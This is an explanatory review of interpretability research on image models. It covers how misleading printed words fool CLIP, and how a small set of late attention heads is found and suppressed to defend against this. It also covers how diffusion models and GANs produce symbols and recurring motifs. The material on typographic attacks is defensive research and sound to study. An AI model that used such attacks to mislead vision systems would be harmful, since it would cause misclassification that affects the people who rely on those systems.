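$$\hat{y}_\ell = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot h_\ell + b_k)$$

Training changes only the probe, not CLIP. A probe that identified the object instead of the word would always give the wrong word, so good results on both labels mean that the vector contains information about both.

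Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five models. This fits the reply about the apple, since information about the object keeps building up in the same vector that encodes the word.

The patches that show the word's letters contain information about them from the start, and the abrupt rise in the probe's accuracy shows only when that information reaches the CLS token. Accuracy generally rose after the attention layers, which move information between patches, and fell after the blocks in between, which process each vector separately. Hufe and colleagues suggest that these blocks compress or discard information. The blocks might also rearrange it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

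An accuracy of 99% is also weak evidence that the probe detects meaning. The researchers used three fonts and 100 category names, and a probe could tell "boar" from "cauliflower" by length alone. In a side experiment, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the images with added words from the originals. It did so perfectly, but it classified many originals that contained real text as having none. It had evidently learned superficial features of the added text instead of a general way to detect writing.

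### Removing the heads that attend to text

If attention carries information about the word to the CLS token, particular attention heads may be responsible. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For the CLS token, a head assigns a weight to every patch and to the CLS token itself. The weights sum to 1, and the head uses them to average information from the patches and the CLS token, then adds the result to the CLS vector.

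Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention to the patches falls on text. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photos, so they knew which patches contained it. If $A_t(x)$ is a head's weight on patch $t$ in image $x$, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 for patches with text and 0 for the rest, the typographic attention score is

$$T = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\sum_t \mathbb{1}(t)\, A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)}$$

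If a head gives the CLS token a weight of 0.4 and the patches 0.6, of which 0.45 falls on text, its share for that image is 0.45/0.6, or 75%. A head's score is the sum of its shares over all images in $\mathcal{D}$. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and all of them were in the second half of the layers. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after the layers with these heads.

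Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of any picture would also score well, so the researchers used the score only to decide the order in which to test heads. They went down the list and removed a head if this improved accuracy on mislabeled images, stopping before accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. They removed a head by setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero.

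The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the removal. In the last column, CLIP had to pick from a short list the word that appeared in a picture.

| Model | Heads removed | Mislabeled images | Ordinary images | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
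| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The researchers removed at most 10.1% of a model's heads, and accuracy on mislabeled images rose by up to 22.06 points. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell by less than one point, although ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food. Accuracy under sticky-note attacks also rose, by 9 to 31 points on three collections. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, misleading text had lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%.

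Removing the heads changed the model's answers, so this result, unlike the probe results, is evidence that the model uses the word. The removal also impaired reading far more than object recognition, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

The models could still read many words after the heads were removed, so other parts of the models also carry information about text. Hufe and colleagues also used separate software to find and blur the text, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could be recovered. For ViT-B, blurring raised accuracy on mislabeled images to 68.5%, and removing eight heads achieved 92% of that gain. For ViT-G, blurring raised accuracy to 79.6%. Removing heads raised it by 22.06 points, the largest improvement for any of the five models, but this was only 67% of the gain from blurring.

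### Turning the attention up and down

Hufe and colleagues also changed the selected heads' attention by degrees. They set the weight on the CLS token to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights on the patches to fill the remainder:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\,\alpha,\; (1-\alpha)\frac{A_1}{\sum_t A_t},\; (1-\alpha)\frac{A_2}{\sum_t A_t},\; \dots \right]$$

If a head gives the CLS token a weight of 0.6 and two patches weights of 0.1 and 0.3, setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 raises the patches' weights to 0.15 and 0.45. The second patch still has three times the weight of the first, but the head now passes on more from both. At $\alpha = 1$, it passes on nothing from the patches.

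The printed word had less influence on the model's answer as $\alpha$ rose and more as it fell. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this, but the equation and the main text agree.) Because the attack got stronger when the same heads passed on more, the result suggests that removing them didn't help only by disturbing the model in some lucky way.

The heads seem to make a similar adjustment on their own. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head gave the patches more weight when the image contained text. The ordinary photos with unusually high weights on the patches contained incidental text, such as watermarks.

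The test still changes everything these heads pass on from the patches, not only the word. Moving attention from the text patches to other patches, with $\alpha$ fixed, would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the rest.

### What a head passes on

A head can attend to a label without passing on the word. It might pass on the color of the paper, for instance. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore score heads by what they pass on as well as where their attention falls. Let $c_j$ be the vector a head would pass on from patch $j$, and $u$ a direction in that head's space. The amount of $u$ in the head's output is

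$$F(u) = \sum_j A_j \,(c_j \cdot u)$$

The weights $A_j$ come from raw attention scores $s_j$. If the raw score for one patch rises slightly, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,\big(c_j \cdot u - F(u)\big)$$

Suppose a text patch and a background patch each have a weight of one half. If the text patch contains 2 units of $u$ and the background none, $F(u)$ is 1. The rates are then 0.5 for the text and −0.5 for the background, so more attention to the text would strengthen $u$. If both patches contain 1 unit, both rates are zero, however much attention the text gets.

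For each direction, the researchers average the positive rates over the text patches and, separately, over the other patches. The score is the text average divided by the sum of the two averages. Nobody knows in advance which directions correspond to writing, so the researchers draw many at random and average their scores.

In this average, a random direction $u$ is as likely as its opposite. Reversing $u$ reverses the sign of every rate, which changes the score in the example from 1 to 0. If all the text patches in an image have rates of the same sign, the average over a direction and its opposite can't exceed one half. High scores therefore require text patches that differ from one another, as patches with different letters would.

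Liu and colleagues searched the last fifth of the layers, using 1,280 images with added text and no object labels. The search took less than a minute per model. They then set $\alpha$ to 1 in the selected heads. On mislabeled images, this was on average 6.1 points more accurate than the earlier method, which they reran on a similarly small sample. Compared with the results Hufe and colleagues published, the advantage averages 4.6 points on the three shared test sets, and more than half of it comes from a set with fewer than 200 images. Liu and colleagues' results support the earlier conclusion that a minority of late heads accounts for much of the effect, and suggest that attention alone is an imperfect way to find them.

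In a follow-up, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) computed each head's score with learned directions instead of random ones and compared it with the effect of suppressing that head alone. The rank correlation was 0.57 in ViT-B/16 and 0.35 in ViT-H/14, so the score is a useful but rough guide.

They also replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes. The new ranking of the heads correlated with the old one at 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14, so the score mostly detects writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B/16, a blank border predicted which heads mattered nearly as well as words did, which suggests that some of that model's "text" heads attend to borders in general. In ViT-H/14, shapes that weren't writing were much worse predictors than words. A high score therefore doesn't show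 that a head passes on which word is in the picture. The evidence for that is that suppressing the heads makes the model choose the printed word less often.

The results carry over only weakly to vision-language models. When Liu and colleagues set the output of the selected heads to zero in seven of these models, accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. Many of these models have no CLS token, so the researchers chose heads by their effect on the patch in the top left corner, which may be a poor substitute. Hufe and colleagues had also anticipated that information about a word could bypass the CLS token, because the language model in such a system often receives the patch vectors themselves.

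## What controlled variations of a generated image show

A model that reads marks well may still draw them badly, so researchers also study what generators produce. One advantage of generated images is that a researcher can make the same picture again with a single thing changed. The image $x$ depends on the starting noise $z$ and the prompt $c$:

$$x = G(z, c)$$

A number called the seed determines the noise $z$, which includes any noise the sampler adds during generation. The same model with the same settings, seed and prompt gives the same image, so if only the prompt changes, any difference in the image comes from that change.

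### Same prompt, different noise

Suppose a model generates 100 images from the prompt "a heart", each with a different seed, and 97 of them show red hearts. The hearts appear in all sizes and at all angles, about half of them on a white background. The model may then associate red with the word "heart", while the prompt seems to leave size, angle and background open. If the same 100 seeds with the prompt "a spade" also give a white background about half the time, the background has little to do with hearts.

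For a measurement $f$, such as the share of red pixels, the effect of changing the prompt from $c$ to $c'$ is the average difference over the seeds:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, f(G(z_i, c')) - f(G(z_i, c)) \,\right]$$

Reusing the seeds makes this estimate more precise. If $f$ has variance $\sigma^2$ under both prompts and its two values for the same seed have correlation $\rho$, each difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.8$, this is a fifth of the variance for unrelated seeds, so a fifth as many images give the same precision.

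A property that stays constant may be only a default. If "a blue heart" produces a well-formed blue heart, the model can separate the shape from the color, and red is just what it draws when the prompt doesn't mention a color. Constancy also depends on the sampler. Most text-to-image models use guidance, in which the sampler predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

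$$\hat{\epsilon} = (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - \gamma\,\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$$

A higher $\gamma$ makes the images fit the prompt better but usually also makes them more alike. The 97 red hearts might become 80 at a lower $\gamma$, even with the same model weights.

### Switching units off and on

Changing the seed or the prompt doesn't reveal which part of the network produces a given object. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for such parts in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. A GAN turns a short vector of random numbers into an image in a single pass. It learns to produce images that a second network, trained to separate generated images from real ones, classifies as real. The GANs in this study took no prompt, and each produced one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms.

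All the information about the finished image passes through each layer, so a layer's activations certainly contain information about any tree in the picture. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether particular units (channels, in these networks) represent trees. They used segmentation software to outline the objects in each generated image, enlarged each unit's map of activations to the size of the image, and marked where it exceeded a threshold. The score for a unit is the area where the marked region and the object overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers:

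$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{active} \cap \text{object}|}{|\text{active} \cup \text{object}|}$$

If a unit is active on 200 pixels, a tree covers 300, and they share 150, the score is 150 divided by the 350 pixels in either area, or 0.43. One unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of different colors and materials, seen from different viewpoints.

A unit can match tables without helping to draw them, so the researchers also intervened. They set a group of units $U$ to zero, which gives the image $x_a$, and then to a high constant value, which gives $x_i$. If $s_c$ measures how much of object $c$ is present, the average causal effect is

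$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Because there are far too many possible groups of units to try them all, the researchers gave each unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, optimized the strengths to increase the effect, and ranked the units by their optimized strengths.

Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, with a different 20 for each kind of object. Tables and chairs only got smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove when the GAN has learned to treat them as less optional, as with chairs in a conference room. But tables may depend on more than 20 units. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 units matched tables or their parts. Switching off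 20 units for every kind of object can't show which explanation is right.

Whether an object could be added depended on the location. When the researchers switched on 20 door units at a spot on a building in a church scene, a door appeared in a size and style that fit the building. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Later layers must have suppressed the change there, so a unit's effect depends on how the rest of the network processes its activation.

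The researchers also found 20 units that caused visible flaws. On images that strongly activated these units, switching them off lowered the FID, a measure of distance from real photos, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement can't be explained by the disruption of switching off units in general.

The main obstacle to identifying units for symbols is the segmentation software's list of labels, which covered 336 kinds of object, 29 parts and 25 materials. One unit was consistently active on white bars across the top and bottom of the image, but the software gave it no confident label because it had none for abstract shapes. A unit for hearts or watermarks could go unnoticed for the same reason. At least half of the people who viewed a unit's top images agreed on one word for 201 of the 512 units, but the software confidently labeled only 154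 of these.

### Directions, and where a diffusion model keeps an image

One can also change a property of a GAN's image without editing units, by moving the starting vector $z$ along a direction $v$. The generator then produces $G(z + \alpha v)$. This works best when the vector describes the whole image and different directions control different properties, which was often true of GANs.

Diffusion models, however, divide an image's properties among their layers, and Schaerf finds no single vector in them that could replace a GAN's starting vector. Any normal draw of the starting noise gives a sensible picture, but a small change to the noise can produce a completely different one, and the noise mostly affects composition. The compressed image that many models decode at the end is closer to a JPEG file than to a description. The narrowest layer inside the network has a different state at every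 time-step, and skip connections carry information past it.

This is a reason not to treat $z$ as a description in which one coordinate or direction stands for "heart". It does not affect comparisons between seeds and prompts, because $z$ and $c$ still determine the output.

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, got around the problem by looking for directions in the outputs instead. They generated about 5,000 images from one prompt with different seeds and used CLIP to turn each one into a vector. Principal component analysis then gave the direction in which these vectors vary most, the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For each direction $v_i$, they trained a small add-on to the diffusion model's weights, called a slider. If $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that slider $i$ causes in an image's CLIP vector, its training loss is

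$$L_i = 1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i,\, v_i)$$

The loss is zero when the slider moves images exactly along $v_i$. Finding 64 directions took less than two hours on one graphics processor. A language model named each direction from pairs of images with and without the slider.

The analysis of the 5,000 images is evidence about what can vary when the prompt stays the same. For example, images of a person varied more than images of waterfalls, and the 50th direction for "person" accounted for about as much variation as the 20th for "waterfalls". The sliders are weaker evidence. They are trained to produce a change, so a slider that works shows that small adjustments to the weights can produce that change, but not that the original model already had a control for it.

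Images made with three random sliders were also more diverse than those from the base model. This is useful to artists, but it means the sliders produce images that the prompt alone would rarely produce.

The directions also depend on CLIP. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the directions inherit CLIP's biases and may miss culturally specific ideas. If CLIP gives similar vectors to a heart and the written word "love", one slider may control both. Replacing CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, gave directions for age and facial appearance, some of which also worked on dogs. Because the directions have to be at right angles, they can also mix properties that tend to occur together. If the glossy hearts in a sample are mostly red and the matte ones mostly pink, the first direction may combine gloss and color.

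Gandikota and colleagues compared the diffusion model SDXL with SDXL-DMD, a version that needs only four steps. On 30,000 prompts, SDXL-DMD had an FID of 15.52, compared with 11.72 for SDXL (lower is better), and adding sliders to SDXL-DMD reduced its FID to 12.12. They attribute the gap between the two models to a loss of variety when developers compress a model into a faster one. If a fast model draws the same heart from every seed, the compression may be responsible, rather than anything the original model learned about hearts.

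### A word as a mixture of other words

The prompt can also be split into parts. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion to make 100 images of a concept, then looked for a mixture of other words that would produce similar images. The model's text encoder has about 50,000 tokens, which are words, parts of words, names and even emojis, each with its own vector $w_i$. A small network assigns every token a weight $\alpha_i$, and the 50 tokens with the largest weights form an artificial word:

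$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

Training adjusts the weights so that Stable Diffusion can remove noise from the 100 images when prompted with the artificial word. A second term in the loss favors weights that make the 50 tokens account for most of the full mixture.

To find out which tokens matter in one picture, Chefer and colleagues remove a token and generate the picture again from the same seed. If the two pictures are nearly identical as measured by CLIP, they leave the token out and test the next one. When they removed "Monet" from the mixture for a painter, the painting in the picture disappeared. They can also change a token's weight gradually. The mixture for "crane" contained "stork", and reducing the weight of "stork" changed the structure of the machine in the picture. They conclude that the model used both meanings of "crane" at once, taking the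 surface from the machine and the shape from the bird. "Heart" would be a natural word to test, since it also names an organ and a suit of cards.

The mixtures reproduced the concepts well. Across 188 concepts, their images had an FID of 9.8 relative to images from the original words, while the best alternative method scored 18.2. Two sets of images from the original words differed by 7.1, so 9.8 is close to the best one could expect. The mixtures were also fairly stable. With three different sets of training images and random starts, 72% to 80% of the ten strongest tokens were the same every time.

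But the model may not handle the original word as a mixture, even if a mixture reproduces the pictures. Removing "stork" shows what that word contributes to the artificial word, but the prompt "a crane" might lead to the same shape through a different process. Subtracting a little of the vector for "stork" from the vector for "crane" itself would be a more direct test.

The list of tokens is also hard to interpret on its own. "Link" by itself produced a video game character, but in the mixture for a bridge it added a solid connection between the two sides. If two tokens have the same effect, the procedure drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so a token's absence from the final list doesn't mean it had no effect.

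### The layers that pass on a written word

The result of an intervention is easier to check when the image contains written text, because software can read the word. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) searched three diffusion models for the layers that determine which word appears.

Prompts enter these models through attention. In the simplest version, each location in the image has a query $Q$, and each token of the prompt has a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer computes

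$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. A location therefore receives a mixture of the tokens' values, with the most weight on tokens whose keys match its query. The researchers ran a model on a prompt such as "A sign that says 'spring'" and saved the keys and values for the prompt's tokens. They then generated an image for "A sign that says 'summer'", replacing the keys and values in one layer with the saved ones. If the sign now says "spring", that layer is enough to change the word.

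Three of the 70 attention layers in SDXL had a strong effect, as did one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). In each model, these layers contain less than 1% of the parameters.

The next table shows how well the text in the picture matches a word, where 1 is a perfect match. The score compares characters, so even unrelated words get some credit for shared letters.

| Model | Prompt's own word, no replacement | Other word, no replacement | Other word, after replacement |
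|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.354 | 0.206 | 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.554 | 0.244 | 0.475 |
| SD3 | 0.544 | 0.231 | 0.333 |

The difference between the first two columns is roughly the most the score could rise if the word changed completely. In SDXL, that difference is about 0.148 (0.354 − 0.206), and replacing the three layers' inputs raised the score by 0.118, about 80% of it. That share is about 75% for DeepFloyd IF but only 33% for SD3. Editing through the single SD3 layer worked better in a separate test with plain signs, where it scored 0.68. A rival editing method that isn't confined to one layer scored 0.90 in that test but changed more of the picture. So one layer has a large influence on the text in SD3, but other layers seem to contribute as well.

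Staniszewski and colleagues also replaced the scene description along with the word, for example by using a prompt about a book cover to change a picture of a sign. The word changed, but the rest of the picture still matched the original description much better than the new one. The layers received both parts of the new prompt but passed on mainly the word, which is good evidence that they are selective. This parallels the small group of heads that carry a printed word into CLIP's image vector.

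This is evidence about how the prompt influences the picture, not about where the model stores the shapes of letters. Other layers could produce most of those shapes once they have received the word. Training only the three SDXL layers on more pictures with text raised the score on plain signs from 0.34 to 0.43, so these layers do affect how well the model writes. The experiments don't establish whether the same layers handle symbols that aren't text. A simple test would be to replace "a sign that says 'love'" with "a sign that shows a heart" in those layers alone.

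### Drawing a character after seeing it once

An image generator's training data contains many hearts, so a heart is a poor test of whether it can learn a new symbol. In one-shot drawing, the model is given a single example of an unfamiliar character and has to draw new versions of it. Lake and colleagues set this task in 2015 with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. People can do the same task, so the model's drawings can be compared fairly with theirs, which isn't possible with generated photographs.

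Lake and colleagues evaluated the results with a visual Turing test, in which judges had to tell characters drawn by people from characters drawn by a machine. A judge who is right only half the time can't tell them apart. But a machine could do well by slightly varying its example, because the test doesn't measure whether its drawings are as varied as people's.

*Diversity vs. Recognizability* (2022) introduced two scores to deal with this. *Latent Representation Matters* (Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which one score measures how recognizable the drawings are as the intended character, and the other, originality, measures how much they differ from the example. A photocopy of the example would be perfectly recognizable but have no originality, while a random scribble would be original but unrecognizable. The two scores resemble Hofstadter's two conditions for a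 program that draws the letter A, which should produce every A and nothing else.

*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) used this framework to compare people with several kinds of generator. Diffusion models came closest to people, but a noticeable gap remained. The study suggests that people may rely on a few highly distinctive features of the example.

Boutin and colleagues narrowed the gap between humans and machines in this task by changing the compressed codes in which their diffusion models worked. They compared six ways of training these codes, and two worked best. One pulls the code for each drawing toward the code for the example of its category. The other trains the code to stay the same when the drawing is distorted, while keeping its coordinates uncorrelated so that they don't repeat information. They conclude that the gap is "almost closed".

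Their main results, however, come from quick sketches of everyday objects, with 550 categories for training and 115 for testing. They report the Omniglot results in an appendix. There, they held back three characters from each alphabet, 150 in all, so the models had trained on most of every alphabet before drawing a new character from it. Holding back whole alphabets would be harder. The example was also a typical one from the center of its category, which makes it a better guide than a random drawing.

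Even a perfect result would show only that the model can draw the character's form, not anything about its sound or meaning. The test isolates this ability because nothing else the model has learned about the symbol can help.

### When a symbol never appears

Sometimes the striking result is that a generator never gets a symbol right. Suppose someone asks for an obscure road sign 300 times and gets no correct drawing. If the model's true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate for which it is still at least 5% is

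$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The 300 failures therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. The rate could still be one in a thousand, since 300 attempts would then all fail 74% of the time. The 1% bound also assumes that the person checking the images recognizes every correct sign. If the checker misses half of them, the bound rises to about 2%.

The bound also applies only to that prompt and sampler. Spreading the 300 images over 30 prompts bounds the average success rate across those prompts, but each prompt then has only ten images, so the rate for any one prompt could still be as high as 26%.

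A model may be able to draw something even if it rarely does so with ordinary prompts. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. The models received numbers for color and size instead of a text prompt. With ordinary inputs, models from some of the five training runs drew small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others kept failing.

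The researchers also tried two other ways of getting the small blue circles. In one, they added or subtracted directions for color and size in the model's internal representation of the input. In the other, they asked for a more exaggerated color, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), where the numbers are red, green and blue values. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps onward.

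By 6,000 steps the model must have learned something that the interventions depended on, because the same interventions failed earlier in training. They therefore didn't simply force the model to produce the answer. Park and colleagues also put the part of a fully trained model that processes the input into earlier versions of the same model, which began to succeed at about the same point in training. The earlier versions that succeeded could evidently draw small blue circles already but didn't yet connect the ordinary input with that ability.

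Incomplete captions made the problem worse. In another experiment, models learned from red triangles, red circles and blue circles, but the researchers removed the word "red" from some descriptions of the red triangles. As they removed it from more descriptions, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. With half the descriptions incomplete, exaggerating the color in the input still produced blue triangles in every run after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary inputs failed in three of five runs even after 2,000. Captions for pictures of red hearts presumably often leave out the color too, so a model that draws a red heart when asked for a green one may have learned that "heart" includes redness.

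Most of this evidence comes from tiny synthetic pictures with two or three properties, and Park and colleagues caution that real concepts are more complicated. They found a similar case with photographs of celebrities. A model that hadn't seen "female" and "with hat" combined in training still failed to combine them when given ordinary inputs after two million steps. Changing its internal representation produced women with hats from about 500,000 steps onward, which tests using only ordinary inputs would have missed.

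## Motifs that return without being asked for

Generators also draw things that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a lighthouse, a photo agency's watermark or the same woman's face. Sometimes a motif keeps coming back because it was common in the training data, but it can also return for several other reasons, most of which have little to do with how common it was.

### 700 runs between a generator and a captioner

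In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. The diffusion model SDXL made a picture from a prompt, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the picture in at most 50 words. That description became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds without human intervention.

The researchers wanted varied starting points, so they had a language model write 100 short scene descriptions, then replaced the least unusual ones over 2,000 steps. They ran each of the 100 prompts at seven temperatures, settings that control how much chance affects LLaVA's choice of words, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room.

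The researchers measured drift by turning each description into a vector and computing the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Late descriptions were about 0.85 to 0.87 away from the start of their run, almost as far as two starting prompts were from each other on average (about 0.90), so hardly any of the original content was left. Consecutive descriptions were closer together, about 0.13 apart at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones, and these distances leveled off after about 20 rounds.

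To find out where the runs ended, they grouped the vectors $u_i$ of the 700 final descriptions with k-means. This method places $K$ centers $\mu_k$ so that the following sum is as small as possible:

$$J(K) = \sum_{i=1}^{700} \min_k \lVert u_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

More centers always allow a smaller sum, so the researchers looked for the point after which adding centers reduced it much less. That gave 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. They call the result "visual elevator music".

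The number 12 is less reliable than the finding that the runs converge. K-means divides any collection of descriptions into groups, and some of these groups are very broad, such as "natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting". Clustering each temperature separately gave 14 to 20 groups. Hintze and colleagues take the drop to 12 for the pooled runs as a sign that all temperatures lead to the same motifs. But pooling can't make motifs disappear, so the drop mainly shows that this way of choosing $K$ is imprecise.

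Some of the overlap between temperatures could also come from the shared starting prompts. If a prompt about a harbor tends to end in a lighthouse at any temperature, the seven sets of endings will look alike even though the endings still depend on the prompt. Comparing runs from the same prompt with runs from different prompts would show how much the starting prompt affects the ending.

A more serious concern is that LLaVA was instructed 100 times per run to write a description "in vivid, artistic terms". It may well have added a little drama each time, and together these additions could turn an ordinary coast into a storm. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites work by Tacheny in which the design of the prompt determined whether a loop of language-model outputs settled down or kept changing. An easy check would be to run the image loop again with an instruction to list the visible objects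 plainly.

The researchers combined four generators with four captioners and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting prompts. All the pairs again ended in clusters of similar images, with slight differences between pairs. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much descriptions changed per round, while the choice of generator explained only 0.2%.

This doesn't show that the captioner determines the motifs, because the researchers measured the size of the steps, not where they led. They also calculated the distance from the captioner's text, so its style directly affects the result. The four generators were also not very different, since two were versions of Stable Diffusion and a third was a compressed version of SDXL.

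### The loop as a Markov chain

Neither model receives anything from earlier rounds. The next description $c'$ therefore depends only on the current description $c$ and on chance, which makes the loop a Markov chain. If $G(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the generator makes image $x$ from $c$, and $C(c' \mid x)$ the probability that the captioner then writes $c'$, the probability of going from $c$ to $c'$ is

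$$P(c' \mid c) = \sum_x G(x \mid c)\, C(c' \mid x)$$

Suppose we only distinguish lighthouses from all other scenes. In each round, 10% of the other scenes turn into lighthouses, and 1% of the lighthouses turn into something else. If $s_n$ is the share of runs that show a lighthouse after $n$ rounds, then

$$s_{n+1} = 0.99\, s_n + 0.10\,(1 - s_n)$$

The share stops changing when as many runs leave the lighthouses as arrive:

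$$0.01\, s = 0.10\,(1 - s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{0.10}{0.11} \approx 0.91$$

If no run starts with a lighthouse, 10% of runs contain one after the first round, 82% after 20 and 91% after 100. If every run starts with one, the share falls to the same 91%.

The share of late images that show a lighthouse depends on how often other scenes turn into lighthouses and how often lighthouses survive both models. The calculation doesn't use the training data, so lighthouses could make up one training picture in a thousand and still appear in 91% of late images. If the generator draws a lighthouse 99.5% of the time when the description mentions one, and the captioner mentions it 99.5% of the time when it is there, about 99% survive each round. If only 90% survived, the share would fall to 50%.

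A lighthouse is well suited to persisting from round to round because it has a distinctive outline and a one-word name, and it usually stands alone in the middle of the picture. The fragile peace deal that the prime minister in the example was trying to persuade the public to accept has none of these features. None of the 12 groups is named after a conventional symbol such as a heart, but the models may still have learned such symbols well. Hearts might persist through every round once they appear, but almost never emerge from other scenes.

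The example also helps explain what happened when Hintze and colleagues continued the loop for 1,000 rounds. The image from around round 100 seemed to keep returning, with occasional switches to a different motif. They looked at these runs only superficially and give no count. In the example, a lighthouse lasts 100 rounds on average, and a run of 1,000 rounds leaves the lighthouses about nine times. A 1% chance per round is therefore enough to explain a sudden switch after hundreds of stable rounds, without any special cause.

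A loop without randomness can behave differently. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) imitates a work by the composer Alvin Lucier, who played a recording of his voice into a room, recorded the result and repeated the process. The paper passes a reading of *War and Peace* through the acoustics of each of ten real spaces 50 times. The sound approached whatever each space's acoustics favored, with no random noise to move it away again. The final recordings held evidence about the spaces but hardly any about the novel.

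Consecutive images can be similar before a loop has settled, because small changes can add up. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) used CLIP to compare consecutive images in a similar loop, found that their similarity was generally above 0.75 from the second round on, and concluded that the loop converges quickly. In the lighthouse example, however, 90% of the runs show the same kind of scene before and after the first round, when the share of lighthouses is still 80 percentage points below its final value.

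### When a loop would reveal the training data

Hintze and colleagues suggest that loops could uncover biases in training data. There is a condition under which this would work exactly. Imagine one large collection of images with captions, in which $p(x, c)$ is the frequency of image $x$ with caption $c$. Suppose the generator picks images exactly as often as they occur with a caption, and the captioner picks captions exactly as often as they occur with an image. If the captions already have their frequencies from the collection, the next images do too:

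$$\sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c) = p(x)$$

The same is true of the next captions, so the frequencies stay the same from round to round. As long as the loop can get from any scene to any other, it will approach these frequencies wherever it starts. Griffiths and Kalish proved a similar result in 2007 for a model in which each learner teaches the next. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the previous learner's examples with expectations that all the learners share. If the learners choose each conclusion in proportion to its probability, what they pass on comes to reflect those expectations.

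The actual loop breaks this condition in several ways. The two models learned from different collections. SDXL used guidance, which exaggerates the fit between image and prompt, and LLaVA had to be brief and artistic. LLaVA also ran at a temperature of 0.1, so it nearly always chose the most likely words instead of sampling them in proportion to their probability. Each of these differences can make a common motif much more dominant or replace it with another. Even in a text-only analogue, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) estimates that filtering outputs for quality halved the speed at which successive generations of a language model converged.

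In *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, a reply to the study, Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026) put even more weight on training data. They call the comparison with human cultural transmission "myopic" because large image collections draw heavily on stock photos, shopping sites and pages with English captions. When they tried to reproduce paintings by the Bangladeshi artist SM Sultan with DALL-E 3, the results misrepresented everyday items such as the gamcha, a cotton cloth, and the boti, a kitchen blade, even with long and accurate prompts.

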